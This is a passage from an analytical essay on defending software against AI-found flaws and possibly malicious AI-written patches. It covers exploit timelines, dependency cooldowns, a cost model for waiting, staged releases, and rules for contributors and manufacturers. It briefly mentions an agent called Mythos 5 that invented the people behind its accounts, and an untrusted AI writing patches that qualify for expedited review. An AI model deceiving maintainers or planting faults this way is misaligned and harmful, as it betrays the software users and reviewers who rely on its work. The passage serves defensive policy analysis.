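Attackers have started to do the same. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework built for this purpose. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, relays the security company GreyNoise's account of an attack on print-management servers in late August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and the agents broke into 395 organisations.

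Attackers sometimes don't need the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before the fix was public, working from a rough idea of what it concerned. According to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI as already public, because somebody else can probably find it too.

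Figures for all known attacks show much less change.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from a flaw's public record to its listing as exploited, if within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from public record to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of the record | 28.93% in 2025, 23.43% in the first half of 2026 |
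| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, an estimated −7 days in 2025 |

The VulnCheck figures come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), and the latest Mandiant figure comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The medians differ so much mainly because Lbath and colleagues leave out flaws that attackers took more than 90 days to use, while VulnCheck includes them. Mandiant's mean is negative because many attacks came before the patch, and no deployment schedule can prevent those. Kutscher also says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Lbath and colleagues think either defenders have kept up so far or attackers are not yet using AI on a large scale, and that public records can't show which.

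*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use. An organisation that takes that long could add three days of checking and still patch much sooner by cutting other delays.

### Waiting periods

Most programs rely on *dependencies*, components that other people publish and update. A *cooldown* is a rule that a project must wait some days after a new version of a dependency is published before adopting it.

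When attackers steal a maintainer's account, the malicious releases they publish are usually caught quickly. In September 2025 somebody published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The community caught them in about two hours, but an automatic update tool could easily have installed them by then. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a review by William Woodruff of ten such attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week.

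In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Before that, few projects had chosen one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had, and most of those 135 waited seven days.

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown protects its users only if other people install the bad version first and get hacked. This is partly right, but automatic scanners can examine a release that nobody has installed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* points out that the wait also gives maintainers time to notice that someone has stolen their account. Paterson would have the package index hold every new release for a few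 days before anyone can install it, as Debian does for 2 to 10 days before a package enters its testing version. Somebody would have to run the queue, but this seems the better design because it keeps the benefit of scanning and protects people who never set up a cooldown.

Neither kind of wait would have stopped the xz backdoor. The first backdoored release was public for 34 days before Freund exposed it, longer than the 21-day wait that Nesbitt reports for the security company Snyk's update tool. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, and Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to delay their malware until the wait is over.

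### The exception for security fixes

The main argument against waiting is that some updates fix a known flaw. Willison (2025) notes that an attacker could exploit the flaw during every hour of delay. Savio, in *Dependency cooldown considered harmful*, describes how a waiting period for all updates can halt a project. One tool blocks the fixed version because it is too new, while another blocks the old version because it is vulnerable.

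Many tools therefore exempt security updates from the waiting period. Dependabot still opens them immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the installed version has a published security warning.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's June directive (CISA, 2026) sorts flaws by urgency using four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, federal agencies must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. Agencies may defer lower-risk flaws.

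A dishonest maker would want its patch to qualify for the exception, because bad changes get the least scrutiny there. Tools that rely on an independently published warning are harder to fool than tools that accept the maker's own label. But if an untrusted AI finds a real flaw and also writes the fix, the warning is accurate and the urgency genuine, so the label would not look wrong.

Shortening the wait for a security fix is safer than skipping the checks. Paterson suggests an expedited review in which the automatic checks still finish but a person looks at the release sooner. The fast route could also be limited to patches that contain only the fix, which would exclude patch D.

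### When another day of checking pays

Simple arithmetic shows when waiting is worthwhile. All the numbers here are invented. Let

- *a* be the chance, each day, that somebody attacks the unpatched flaw successfully;
- *q* be the chance that the patch is harmful;
- *f* be the share of the remaining harmful patches that each further day of checking finds.

Suppose that a successful attack and a harmful patch would each cost $1 million. The expected loss from waiting *t* days is then about

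$1 million × (a × t + q × (1 − f)^t)

The first term grows with every day of delay, and the second shrinks as checking finds more harmful patches. Adding up the daily risks slightly overstates the total risk of a long wait.

| Invented case | a | q | f | Install now | Wait 1 day | Wait 3 days | Wait 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | $10,000 | $6,000 | **$4,250** | $7,080 |
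| Attackers already using the flaw | 2% | 1% | 50% | **$10,000** | $25,000 | $61,250 | $140,080 |
| Suspect maker | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | $100,000 | $51,000 | $15,500 | **$7,780** |
| Fault that checks rarely find | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | **$10,000** | $10,500 | $11,570 | $13,980 |

The first day of checking is worthwhile only if *q* × *f* is greater than *a*, the daily risk of attack. For the ordinary flaw, *q* × *f* is 0.5 per cent, so the defender should install at once if *a* is higher than that. If a harmful patch would do ten times as much damage as an attack, because it would reach every machine at once, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. A routine update that closes no known flaw has an *a* close to zero, so waiting adds almost no risk.

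In the last case, installing the patch at once leads to the smallest loss, even though the patch is no safer than before. Waiting doesn't help because the checks rarely find the fault. The defender needs a better check or an independently written fix.

The model also assumes that the patch works. On PatchBench, the best agents' patches leave the flaw open about a fifth of the time. At that rate, a day's delay does only about four fifths as much harm, so waiting becomes more attractive. *f* also depends on what other people do. If a bad release can only be discovered by someone installing it and being harmed, *f* falls to zero when everybody waits. Nobody has measured *q* for AI-written patches, so the model is more useful for showing whether a change in conditions favours a longer or shorter wait than for setting a number of days.

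### Limiting the damage from a bad patch

A *temporary mitigation* makes the flaw harder to attack without changing the program, for example by switching off the affected feature or blocking certain network traffic. In the second case in the table, a mitigation that stopped 19 out of 20 attacks would cut the daily risk from 2 to 0.1 per cent, making three days of checking worthwhile again. Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, reports similar advice from Dick O'Brien of Symantec, who wants organisations to assume that attackers will exploit their flaws. If the patch contains a fault that waits for a trigger, a mitigation does nothing directly about it and only allows more time to look for it.

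In a *staged release*, an organisation installs the patch on a few machines before the rest. If it starts with 1 per cent of its machines, a fault that appears immediately affects only that 1 per cent. CrowdStrike adopted staging after its outage for this reason. The other machines stay vulnerable until the patch reaches them. A fault triggered by a particular date, or by a message from whoever planted it, will pass every stage. The first group should at least include every kind of system in use, because a fault may affect only some kinds, as the xz backdoor did.

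Monitoring can catch such a fault once it becomes active, for example when it connects to an unfamiliar address. Investigators then need old logs to find out how it got in. Kutscher reports that intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days.

Quickly reverting to the previous version stops a faulty patch from doing further harm, but it also reopens the original flaw, so the defender should restore the temporary mitigation first. If the fault has already been triggered, reverting won't recover stolen passwords or remove other malware. Mandiant has seen ransomware groups delete backups, so the old version should be stored where a compromised machine cannot reach it.

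Reduced privileges help even if nobody notices the fault. If the part of an antivirus program that unpacks files has no network access and can read only the file in front of it, a backdoor there can do little whenever it is triggered. The evidence for this is moderate at best. Lbath and colleagues cite Chrome's isolation of websites from one another, after which reports of one class of serious bug fell from nine to two in six months. They found no measured results for giving users and programs only the access they need, and no test of any of these defences against AI attackers.

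### Rules for contributors and manufacturers

Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation tells developers to verify an AI-made fix rather than presume it is complete. According to the guide, AI is most reliable when it has been told what to fix and the change is confined to a few neighbouring lines. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) asks people who find flaws with AI to test their proposed fix and review everything before sending it. It adds that maintainers may get a better patch from the same model because they know the code.

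Some software projects have set rules for AI-generated contributions. The Linux kernel's documentation allows AI assistance, but a human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and an "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool. Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a similar principle of human accountability in 2025. Gentoo, another distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the machine emulator QEMU did so in 2025, partly because of doubts about copyright.

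These rules establish who answers for a bad patch if the submitter is honest. The Mythos 5 agent invented the people behind its accounts, and a reviewer usually can't tell from the code whether the submitter broke a ban. A human signature also doesn't show that the signer could have found a planted fault.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main legal responsibility on the manufacturer of a product, whoever or whatever wrote its code. The act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available.

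Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- exercise due diligence over components from other suppliers, including open-source ones;
- test the security of their products regularly;
- fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute security updates promptly, generally free of charge;
- separate security updates from new features where technically feasible;
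- report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix they have written.

Separating updates should make patches easier to review. But the Act requires both prompt fixes and effective testing and doesn't specify how to balance them, so the manufacturer has to decide. The Act doesn't cover volunteers who do not supply software commercially, and it places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects. An AI company that donates a patch would not normally become the manufacturer of the products that include it, so the company that sells such a product is answerable for code it didn't write and may not have read.

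### Who pays for the checking

The amount to check is growing quickly. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 public vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, though few records show whether an AI found the flaw. Maintainers had fixed 25 per cent of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, and only 5 per cent of those that Anthropic sent directly. They had fixed 94 per cent of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, a much smaller and more selective programme. The programmes cover different software and some reports are newer than others, so human review cannot explain all of the difference in fix rates.

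The ImageMagick maintainer estimated that a security report takes between 30 minutes and an hour to read and understand. If each of Anthropic's 29,000 candidate flaws takes as long, reading them all would take 14,500 to 29,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.9 million before anyone had tested a patch. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of projects and relies on volunteers, took in about $2.4 million in 2024. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million, so money is very unevenly spread among open-source organisations.

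Suppliers of AI fixes tend to offer more automation as a way to reduce maintainers' work. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that Google's bug-finding service adds to that work and propose automated patches to reduce it, though somebody still has to check the patches. Lbath and colleagues argue that funders should pay for review, patches and adapting fixes to older versions before they pay for more bug-finding. Paterson would charge companies that want their own releases reviewed quickly and use the money to support security work for everyone.

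The best argument for making AI companies pay is that they decide how many reports and patches to send, while maintainers have to read them. Paying for each review would give a company a reason to filter its output first, as Microsoft's researchers did in the MDASH pilot. The argument against is that a correct free patch benefits everybody who uses the software, and a charge might lead AI companies to send fewer patches. Businesses that sell products built on open-source code could reasonably pay instead, since they profit from that code and will soon have a legal duty to look after it.

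Payment also creates a conflict of interest if the AI company chooses the reviewer, because a reviewer who rejects too many patches might lose the work. A common fund, paid into by AI companies and large users, would reduce this problem. A foundation or the maintainers could choose the reviewers and pay them the same whether they approve or reject a patch. Foundations already accept money from AI companies. Paterson notes that the Python Software Foundation received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for supply-chain security.
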